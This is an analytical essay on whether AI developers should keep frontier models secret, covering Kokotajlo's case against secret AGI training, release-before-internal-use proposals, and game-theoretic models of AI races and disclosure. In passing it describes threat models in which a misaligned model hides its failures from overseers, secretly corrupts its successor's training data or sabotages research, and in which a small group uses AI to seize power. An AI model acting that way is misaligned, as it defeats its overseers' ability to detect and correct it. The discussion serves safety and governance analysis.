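- *goals*, meaning what the organisation is trying to build and for whose benefit.

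In the short run, openness lets more people use existing code and ideas, which cost almost nothing to copy. Over a few years, a firm that cannot keep an idea to itself may also earn less from it and do less research. Bostrom gives several reasons why this might not matter much, including that copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and that talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He concludes that one developer becoming somewhat more open would plausibly speed up progress, that requiring everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down, and that faster progress is probably good in the short and medium term.

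In the long run, Bostrom worries about a race to build advanced AI. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months on a safety method that delays its model and still finish first. If it publishes its code and its lead shrinks to two months, it can no longer use that method without losing. So Bostrom thinks openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could be harmful around the time advanced AI arrives, and some formal models of races support this concern. He considers openness about safety methods and goals good in both the short and the long run. He favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise an organisation's plans.

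In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) also considered each aspect of openness separately, and thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create advanced AI and to choose its values.

Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences when Bostrom wrote, and the practical question was whether companies should publish even more. The current dispute is over whether the public should know what a company's best model can do, or even that it exists.

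### The case for secrecy

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued the forms that dangerous information can take. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous. A general idea may be enough for someone with the skill to work out the details, and sometimes demonstrating that something is possible encourages others to try it. Even well-known facts can become more dangerous when people draw attention to them, because this can help an attacker with many options choose which one to pursue.

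A frontier model's weights are dangerous data because a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it and can then try to remove its safeguards. Training methods are easier to steal, since an employee can memorize the main idea. Even without technical detail, every rival would learn from an announcement that a model can do most of a laboratory's research that the goal is within reach.

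AI Futures Project is sceptical of most delays to public release, but accepts in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) that holding back the first models that could help someone commit a catastrophic attack would probably reduce the danger of misuse in the short term. A developer could also permanently keep its public models weaker than its best one, so that defenders always have a stronger model than attackers. This would take discipline and cost a lot of revenue.

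Public access can also help competitors, who can use a strong model for their own research or train a weaker model on its outputs (*distillation*). The AI Futures Project calls this speedup of other people's research "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing models.

These arguments justify different amounts of secrecy. The risk of theft is a reason to guard a model's weights and methods, and the risk of misuse is a reason to restrict who can use the model and for what. Neither risk gives a developer much reason to hide the model's existence, although thieves would need to know about the model to target it. The main argument for also hiding its existence and capabilities is that revealing them could provoke rivals, so the case for complete secrecy depends heavily on how rivals would react.

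Developers can be open without publishing everything. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers who publish model weights should base how open they are on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Publishing weights requires particular caution because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas it can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers.

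Secrecy can also fail. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He also suggests that secrets might leak faster as a country's technological lead grows, so that the country could never stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy. New inventions would then give both sides more destructive weapons without lengthening the lead. If the same is true of AI, a company that races far ahead in secret will mostly give others more to steal.

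### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attacked secrecy directly in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies already keep new capabilities to themselves for a while; he guessed three to nine months. The first company to build AGI will want to stay quiet for longer, because it will fear a public backlash, a harder race and a possible shutdown. It will need fewer people to keep the secret, since the AI will do much of the research.
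2. Only a few dozen people will then be checking whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their concerns to act on.
3. Some failures of alignment (cases where a system's aims differ from the ones its makers intended) lead the system to prevent people from noticing them. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, one such failure can be catastrophic, and a small group in a hurry will probably miss it.
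4. If the system does turn out to be aligned, the same small group will have unprecedented power over everybody else.
5. The Chinese government will find out anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the American public in the dark.

The second and third steps assume that more people would catch more failures. Kokotajlo compares the situation with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes but fewer calculations and more speculation. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of how people might lose control of AI as "nascent", with no settled methods of measurement. If Cotra is right, outside critics are especially useful, because a small team can apply an established test competently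 but needs people who disagree with it when nobody knows which test to use.

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. This is a guess about how many people would be thinking about it. The number of failures they find could grow much more slowly, because outsiders may duplicate each other's work and, without access to the model, can only criticise what the company has written about it.

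He again uses the Manhattan Project as his example for the fifth step. Its leaders hid the project from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. The example shows that secrecy can fail in this way, but a single wartime project is weak evidence about AI companies.

He also expects the company to tell the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. On this view, telling a few officials could make a secret project more secure without subjecting it to much outside scrutiny.

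### His change of mind and the replies

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity, because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder and the best protection was for responsible people to build AGI first. By 2025 he thought rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not milestones were announced, and that even responsible people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He says he isn't confident in this view, and is even less confident in the specific policies he proposes.

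The policies are a compromise that would let the public know what the latest systems can do, and watch and criticise the people making the decisions, without giving terrorists the model weights. Once a model reached certain benchmark scores, the company would publish its best internal results. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish a *safety case*, a document explaining why the company believes it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise that document without asking permission.

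One commenter on the essay suggested that secrecy might keep American competitors and the developers of open models further behind than it keeps China, because American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published results could show these competitors which line of research works and help them raise money. The commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much publication would speed them up.

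The reply was that the industry and its investors already mostly know what is happening, while the public has to rely on rumours that are easy to dismiss as hype. A credible disclosure would therefore inform the public more than it would inform competitors. A second point in the reply was that a closer race matters for safety only if companies spend less on safety when their rivals are close behind. The commenter then suggested that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones. A general disclosure rule cannot direct information that way, and it may disadvantage careful companies the most if they also protect their secrets best.

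These replies weaken Kokotajlo's fifth step but not the others. A government could get the extra scrutiny while helping competitors less if it required access for independent researchers under confidentiality and published only summary results.

### Secrecy and the seizure of power

The fourth step is that secrecy helps a small group use AI to seize power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue. This step does not depend on any technical failure.

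Anyone who wants to take over a country normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and each of them can refuse or raise the alarm. AI systems that follow orders could replace some of these people. If outsiders don't know what the systems can do, legislators, courts and rival companies have little reason to prepare a defence.

Kokotajlo adds that the people in charge need not start out wanting to rule. They might fear a trial over earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid one. Secrecy would make this worse by giving them more to hide.

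Disclosure may not spread power. In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader argued that whoever chooses a superintelligent system's goals will hold the power after it is built. The reader predicted that if the developers went public, the government would take control of that choice, moving the overwhelming power from a company's executives to a president. The reader also saw no existing way for humanity as a whole to make the choice.

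This is a good argument against relying on publicity alone. It doesn't show that secrecy is better, because a president can also take control of a secret project, and fewer people would then be able to object. But the value of disclosure depends on whether legislatures, courts and the press can still restrain the government that receives the information.

### Releasing a model before using it to build the next one

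In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Jacob Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research and development. He argues that the gap between internal and public models reduces transparency and intensifies the AI race. For Anthropic, he estimates that this gap averages about five points on a capability index.

In December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, combined this idea with a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested. Under Patel's rule, no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The process would go like this:

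1. A company trains a model and takes as long as it needs to add safeguards.
2. It releases the model to the public.
3. For at least 90 days, outsiders use the model while the company may not use it to develop a stronger one.
4. After that, the company may use it for this purpose, and the successor goes through the same steps.

Developers who use each model to help build the next could then produce at most about four such models a year. The public would see each one before its successor existed.

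Patel mainly argues that building a successor is a much more dangerous use. A criminal who gets past the safeguards can do only what the current model makes possible, whereas a model that secretly corrupts its successor's training data could pass its aims on to a more capable system. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said internal safeguards had often not been in place. The AI Futures Project reached a similar position a few months before Patel. It reasons that although a takeover might happen after a public release, the AI doing the research beforehand determines the released system's aims, so a safety test just before release may come too late. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it also wants public release to come first.

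Patel goes further and claims that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. I don't think that is right, because a public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will try prompt after prompt to get help making a weapon, which a company's own researchers don't usually do. The internal danger is that the model itself sabotages the work, and a model that can be trusted not to do this could still be easy for a determined stranger to trick. Internal use can still be more dangerous than public use, even though it doesn't pose all the same dangers.

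#### Whether the gap will grow by default

Patel expects companies to hold back their best models for longer unless somebody stops them. Even a constant three-month delay would mean a larger gap in capability between those models and the public ones as progress sped up. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building interfaces, consulting lawyers and teaching the model to make slides. And if each new release threatened more jobs, companies might prefer to improve their models quietly to avoid the public reaction.

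Serving customers might become less important. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage from Patel's essay that cites a leaked investment letter. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems made up about a third of all use of its Claude models, whereas between January and June their share had been under 10%. By the same letter's estimate, training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude took more than 70% of its computing power.

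If these figures are accurate, the company is increasingly the one that benefits most from using its own models, but the figures do not show that it delays releases. Companies still need revenue and investors, and a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Patel's prediction is most plausible for a company that is far ahead and already has enough money to finish what it is building.

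#### Misuse, and models too dangerous to release

One objection is that the rule would give criminals access to dangerous models. Patel answers that companies could take their time over safeguards, and that the public version could refuse to help with weapons or frontier AI research. Refusals work better against biological threats than against cyberattacks. The AI Futures Project notes that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much, but that people defending computer networks need many of the same skills as attackers.

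It concludes overall that delaying release is good for preventing misuse in the near term, unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term. Gradual releases let society learn about the risks, whereas a sudden large jump might catch people unprepared. It considered the risk of catastrophe from the strongest models of mid-2026 quite low, so that conclusion may not apply to their successors.

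Some people think that the best models inside the companies are already too dangerous to release, or soon will be. Patel would say that such a model is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. Under his rule, the danger would be a reason to pause until the safeguards improve, rather than a reason to work in secret. But if the dangers of internal use and public release are as different as I have suggested, the rule would sometimes block a fairly safe internal use because of an unsolved problem with public misuse. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether you want AI research to slow down anyway.

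The rule could also tempt a company to release a model too early, because each month of delay would hold up its research. Or the company could release the model in name only, by charging a price that almost nobody would pay. Regulators would need to define a public release, decide whether a slightly modified model counts as a new one, and find out what employees use unreleased models for. Employees' use of these models is a hidden action, which an outsider could not detect from the release date.

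AdamYedidia, who finds most of the proposal convincing, doubts that a trouble-free public period would show that a model is safe for building its successor. Patel's design gives another reason for doubt. If the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, 90 days of public use would not test the model on that research, which is what the company wants permission to use it for. Independent researchers would have to test that separately, under supervision and with the refusals switched off.

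### Which premises evidence could test

Most of the disagreement is about facts, and some of them are measurable.

| Premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders catch failures that insiders miss | Give separate teams a model with deliberately planted faults and compare what they find; count serious faults that outsiders found after a company's own tests had missed them |
| Foreign rivals learn the secret anyway | Results of simulated break-ins; known thefts; how soon rivals learned of past secret projects |
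| Announcements do not speed rivals up | Rivals' spending, hiring and changes of research direction before and after an announcement |
| The internal-public gap grows by default | Dates and test scores for internal and public models over several generations |
| Building a successor is riskier than public use | Records of incidents in both settings, including near misses; tests of whether models sabotage research tasks |
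| Public access causes little serious misuse | Trials of how much a model helps people without training; records of attempts that safeguards stopped |

A lack of recorded incidents would be weak evidence in some of these rows. A model that hides its failures will leave few records of them, and a company may not notice a successful theft. Developers also hold most of the data on internal models, so outsiders will struggle to test the case for secrecy unless companies share some of that data.

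Measurement cannot determine how much risk is worth taking for earlier benefits. Bostrom notes that the long-run value of openness may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive now or to count the well-being of future generations equally. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a faster and riskier race for the chance of a cure, while someone who weighs everyone who could ever live equally might wait decades to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

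## Models of how knowledge of rivals changes a race

Kokotajlo's case for openness depends partly on his belief that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not they know about each other's progress. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of races in which that belief can be true or false. The models can't predict what a particular company will do, because their competitors are few, nearly identical and perfect at calculating. But the models help identify the conditions under which knowledge of a rival makes a race safer or more dangerous.

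### A race that the best score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Chance gives each one a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
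- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

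μ determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the ablest team will usually win however careful it is. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by being reckless while the stronger team is careful.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

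Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or teams choose full safety if that exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero at full safety.

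If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's (private information), a team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk.

If everyone knows everything (public information), only the top two teams matter. Suppose their capabilities differ by Δ and the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ, its probability of success, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

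A leader cuts safety more when its rival is close behind. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and runs a 90% risk. That leader would prefer to be more careful, but any extra caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to take an even bigger risk and win.

The formulas give these risks of disaster:

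| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first race, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of μ/(*en*) = 2/2 = 1, which is full safety. With private information, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability, *c*/2. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the average risk is about 33%. With public information, the leader takes some risk whenever the capability gap is less than 1, which happens in three races out of four. The average risk across all possible gaps is 42%.

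In the second race the teams dislike each other less, but ability matters little. Teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.5. With private information, a team of ability *c* chooses *c*/1.5, which gives 0.33 for the strongest possible team and 0.22 for the average winner. With public information, the average gap in ability is 1/6. Dividing that by the enmity of 0.5 gives an average safety level of 0.33 and a risk of 67%, so public information is now safer than private information.

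The order reverses because the danger has a different source in each race. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. That is rare when capabilities are widely spread, while near-ties are more common. In the second race, every team's capability is small compared with what it could gain by cutting corners. If teams cannot see each other's capabilities, they all take big risks, but a team that can see it has a clear lead can be a little more careful.

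Both two-team races are safest when the teams know nothing about capability, and Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such information is a hazard. In 2013 they thought total ignorance described AI research fairly well, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. It is a much worse description of companies that test every model they train. For those companies the practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and neither is always safer in the race model. Armstrong and colleagues also noted in a footnote that secrecy could make it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement. The race model has no agreements, so it leaves out this effect.

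### What changes when luck also matters

In that race a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption and kept most of the rest, with two states as the competitors. In their version a higher score only makes victory more likely. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

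1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

Economists call this a logistic contest function. The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the two states do. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one from 2013.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information unless the race was highly decisive. In their main numerical example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private information became the safer of the two above about *m* = 6. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.5, half of what it can gain by abandoning every precaution, wins 95% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that Armstrong's result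 "only holds under high decisiveness".

Learning how capable a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states discover that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to take risks and the one ahead can be careful. If they discover that they are close, they may start to neglect safety. Luck makes this second effect much weaker, because when chance decides most near-ties, a state gains little by sacrificing safety for a tiny advantage. Luck does less to reduce risk-taking when a state doesn't know how capable its rival is. A state that knows it is weak assumes it is probably behind and keeps taking risks, and luck gives this reckless state a better chance of winning.

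Openness can also add little risk in a very decisive race. If *m* is infinite and the other values stay as in the main example, the risk under Armstrong's formulas is about 49% whether information is private or public. Openness adds more risk when capabilities are more widely spread, as in the race with risks of 33% and 42%.

Much depends on how decisive the race to build advanced AI is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology refines something that already exists, or when researchers know which steps remain. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and they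 hid their results and hurried. A developer that can predict what its next AI system will do from the computing power it buys is in a more decisive race than one that is waiting for a new idea. If AI development has become more predictable in this way since 2023, the race model gives less support for publishing capabilities than it did then.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a later model of when countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, uses the same contest function, but with a parameter for technological uncertainty that works in the opposite direction to *m*. The lower the uncertainty, the more certain a country with even the smallest lead is to win.

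Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with past races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles while the Soviet Union had four. In their reading, the Americans behaved like a competitor with private information that thinks it is weak, and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public evidence that a close rival had got ahead. The Americans revived a delayed satellite project and launched their own satellite four months later.

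These cases show that the mechanisms can operate, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and judged the size of the gaps themselves. The missile case also fits the model imperfectly, because Khrushchev was bluffing, which states in the model cannot do.

One extension of the model fits AI better than the basic race does. If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests along the way, the risk rises under all three states of knowledge. Each side then bears the consequences of the other's recklessness whatever it does, so it gains less from its own caution.

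### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the models so far, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the other's choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh model competitors who can respond, and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. That same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up.

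At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate (the *hazard*) that rises or stays the same as the firm gets further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

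Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, which keeps a firm exactly at the safety threshold. Because the hazard can keep rising during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard.

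The outcome then falls into one of three regions. The numbers in brackets are for one of the paper's examples, in which α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½.

- *Only racing*, if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β) (here 0.5). When both firms race instead of pacing, both of their profits grow faster by this amount. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing pays even after allowing for the disaster, and neither firm wants a slowdown.
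- *Racing or pacing*, if the effective hazard is between that number and (1 − *g*)α (here between 0.5 and 1). Both firms would be better off pacing together, except at the very bottom of the range, where it makes no difference. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.
- *Only pacing*, if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. A firm that is ahead now gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up.

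In the middle region, both firms can see that they are in a trap. In one simulation of this region, a leader starts on the safety threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is tiny, but it makes slowing down alone irrational.

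Faster safety research, greater patience and a more dangerous technology all make pacing easier to sustain. But the third region's reassuring name fits only firms that start near the threshold. If safety is already far behind, the leader races forever even in that region, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and expose the leader to the danger in the meantime. The model therefore gives a reason to agree on pacing early.

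#### The lag before a rival can see

In the basic version, each firm can always see how capable the other is. Real developers have internal models that outsiders don't see for some time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. A firm learns what its rival has built only when the rival deploys it.

Suppose the firms are pacing and one of them secretly starts to race. The other goes on pacing for *L* units of time. By the time it finds out, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races flat out. The longer the lag, the bigger the prize for cheating. The result has three parts:

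- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high, but the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)α however far the firms get ahead of safety, they can sustain pacing if and only if *L* is no longer than a critical lag, *L\**. This is the lag at which secret racing earns exactly as much as pacing.
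- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

With a constant hazard, the earlier numbers, and the simulation's discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 for each unit of current profit. If the hazard is 0.9, secret racing is worth 0.34 with no lag and approaches 0.42 as the lag grows, overtaking pacing at a lag of about 0.61. If the hazard is 0.6, it overtakes pacing at a lag of about 0.09. So the less dangerous the firms think the technology is, the sooner they must be able to see each other's work for pacing to remain the better choice. The lags are in the model's units of time, which don't translate into months. In one unit, a firm at full speed multiplies its profit about sevenfold if its rival stands still.

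Pacing requires visibility, which is a reason to shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside a company and track its internal research, and they give the example of METR, which tests frontier models. Brinton and Patel's proposed rule that a company must release a model before using it to build the next would have a similar effect. A shorter lag would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so the firms would still have to agree on pacing and expect each other to keep to it.

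The extension also assumes that an undeployed model is harmless, because the hazard depends only on what the firms have deployed. Many people who want internal models to be visible believe instead that a model is most dangerous while it helps to build its successor. If they are right, a secret sprint would endanger everyone, including the cheating firm, from the first day. Firms would then be somewhat less tempted to cheat, but cheating would be much worse for everyone when it happened.

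### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

A pause poses a narrower problem than pacing because each firm needs to know only whether the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies this problem. In its model, both firms advance at full speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when the last firm stops.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and will then prefer to stop too.

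Fudenberg and Koh next let the news arrive after a random delay. A firm that stops first then falls behind its rival, while the danger keeps growing, until the rival notices. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though both stop in others. If the delay is short enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, and they overshoot the original stopping point by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the delay.

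In the paper's numerical example, firms discount the future at 10% per unit of time, and the cutoff is an average detection delay of 15 units. If a unit is a year, even very slow detection would be enough. The cutoff is this long because the example assumes a very high hazard and firms that are certain their rivals are rational. When each firm suspects that the other might be a fanatic who will never stop, better monitoring can do harm.

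Firms can stop racing in two ways. They can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Fast news about a rival's actions helps a firm that stops first, because a sensible rival will soon reciprocate. But it undermines an agreed date, because each firm is tempted to keep going a little longer until it has proof that the other has stopped. The faster the news, the less a firm loses by waiting, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

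In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is shorter still, stopping becomes possible again. Improving monitoring from poor to moderately good could therefore make an agreement less stable. The exact numbers mean little, but the effect is a reason to combine inspections with a fixed order or a common deadline for stopping, so that neither firm can gain by waiting for the other.

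Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects monitoring to help early in a race and do harm at the end. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is years away from a dangerous system, the leader can take its time over safety. But if the party behind learns that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues this informally and does not derive it from the model. The argument fits the point about decisiveness, since knowing that a rival is close becomes more dangerous as the remaining steps become clearer.

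Tan's formal result seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a higher hazard leads firms to slow down. In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone, because it would hurt the firm that deploys first and the firm that waits equally. The results differ because the models differ in what a cautious firm can achieve. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, so holding back never prevents a deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can influence each other, and one firm's restraint may lead to the other's. Which model is more accurate depends on whether developers can observe and respond to each other's restraint, which monitoring is meant to make possible.

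### Knowing a rival's level and knowing that it complies

Public knowledge about rivals can make the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, but it makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. The results are compatible because competitors use the information differently. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. They have no agreement to monitor, so the information can only change how hard they compete. In the pacing model, a firm can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, but this threat deters the rival only if the firm can see the sprint in time.

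A company can use the test scores of a rival's unreleased model both to judge how close the rival is and, if the two have agreed on a limit, to check whether the limit is holding. An inspector could partly separate these uses by examining both companies' internal models and telling each company only whether the other is within the limit. This works best while both are well below the limit, because a report that they are complying then reveals little about who is ahead. If both are at the limit, they learn from the same report that they are level. If the agreement then collapsed, they would enter the kind of neck-and-neck race in which the teams in Armstrong's model take their biggest risks.

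This suggests that publishing capability scores without an agreement is risky, especially late in a decisive race, and that evidence of compliance is mostly useful once an agreement exists. Neither helps if the firms think the technology is fairly safe, because in Fudenberg and Koh's first region they don't want to slow down at all. Evidence about the danger itself could move them out of that region, although a warning that describes what a model can do may also lead rivals to speed up.

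### What the models leave out

All of these models are about competitors, and several things that matter for control over AI are missing from them.

- *The public.* People outside the race have no votes, no information and no moves. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Even the benevolent planner with whom Tan compares his race adds up the losses of the two racers and nobody else's.
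- *States as regulators.* Governments appear as racers or not at all. No authority inside the models can inspect a firm, fine it or switch off its computers. Tan does consider what would happen if a regulator made the first deployer post a large bond, but he adds the bond to the payoffs from outside. His regulator doesn't have to find anything out, and neither a lobbyist nor a rival government can influence it.
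- *Error about one's own model.* Armstrong's teams may not know how capable they are, but they always know how much risk a given level of safety brings. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. A real developer may believe that it is below the threshold when it has already passed it, and its rivals may share the mistake. Tan allows for one error of this kind, in which each developer thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Each then feels a duty to get there first, and the worse they expect a disaster to be, the stronger that feeling becomes.
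- *Lies and selective disclosure.* The modeller decides who knows what. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that real states choose what to reveal and spy on each other, and that they may disagree about how decisive the race is.
- *Who enters the race.* Apart from Armstrong's, these models have two competitors, and in all of them the number is fixed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, who concentrate on market structure, find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose by succeeding. Above that size, giving each firm more resources has the opposite effect on the risk of catastrophe from the one it has below it.

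## Models of when a developer will warn others

A real developer that discovers a danger in its own model has to choose whether to tell anyone, a choice that competitors in the race models don't face. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly with salespeople and company managers in mind. Their models deal with *verifiable evidence*, which the receiver can check, so its holder can withhold it but not fake it. For example, a test result that outsiders can reproduce is verifiable, but a general assurance that a model is safe is not.

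### Why silence might give everything away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller ends up revealing all of its evidence, including the bad news, if that evidence is verifiable and costs nothing to show. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes of apples. If the seller says that a box holds "at least six", it must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the box must be empty.

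The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a developer's model has a safety rating of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The developer knows the rating and can prove it for free, and customers pay in proportion to the rating they expect.

1. If all developers stayed silent, customers would expect the average rating, 2. A developer with a 3 would earn more by proving it.
2. Once the developers with a 3 have done so, customers know that a silent developer has a 1 or a 2, and expect 1.5. A developer with a 2 now gains by proving that.
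3. Only developers with a 1 are still silent, and customers can work this out, so silence gains them nothing.

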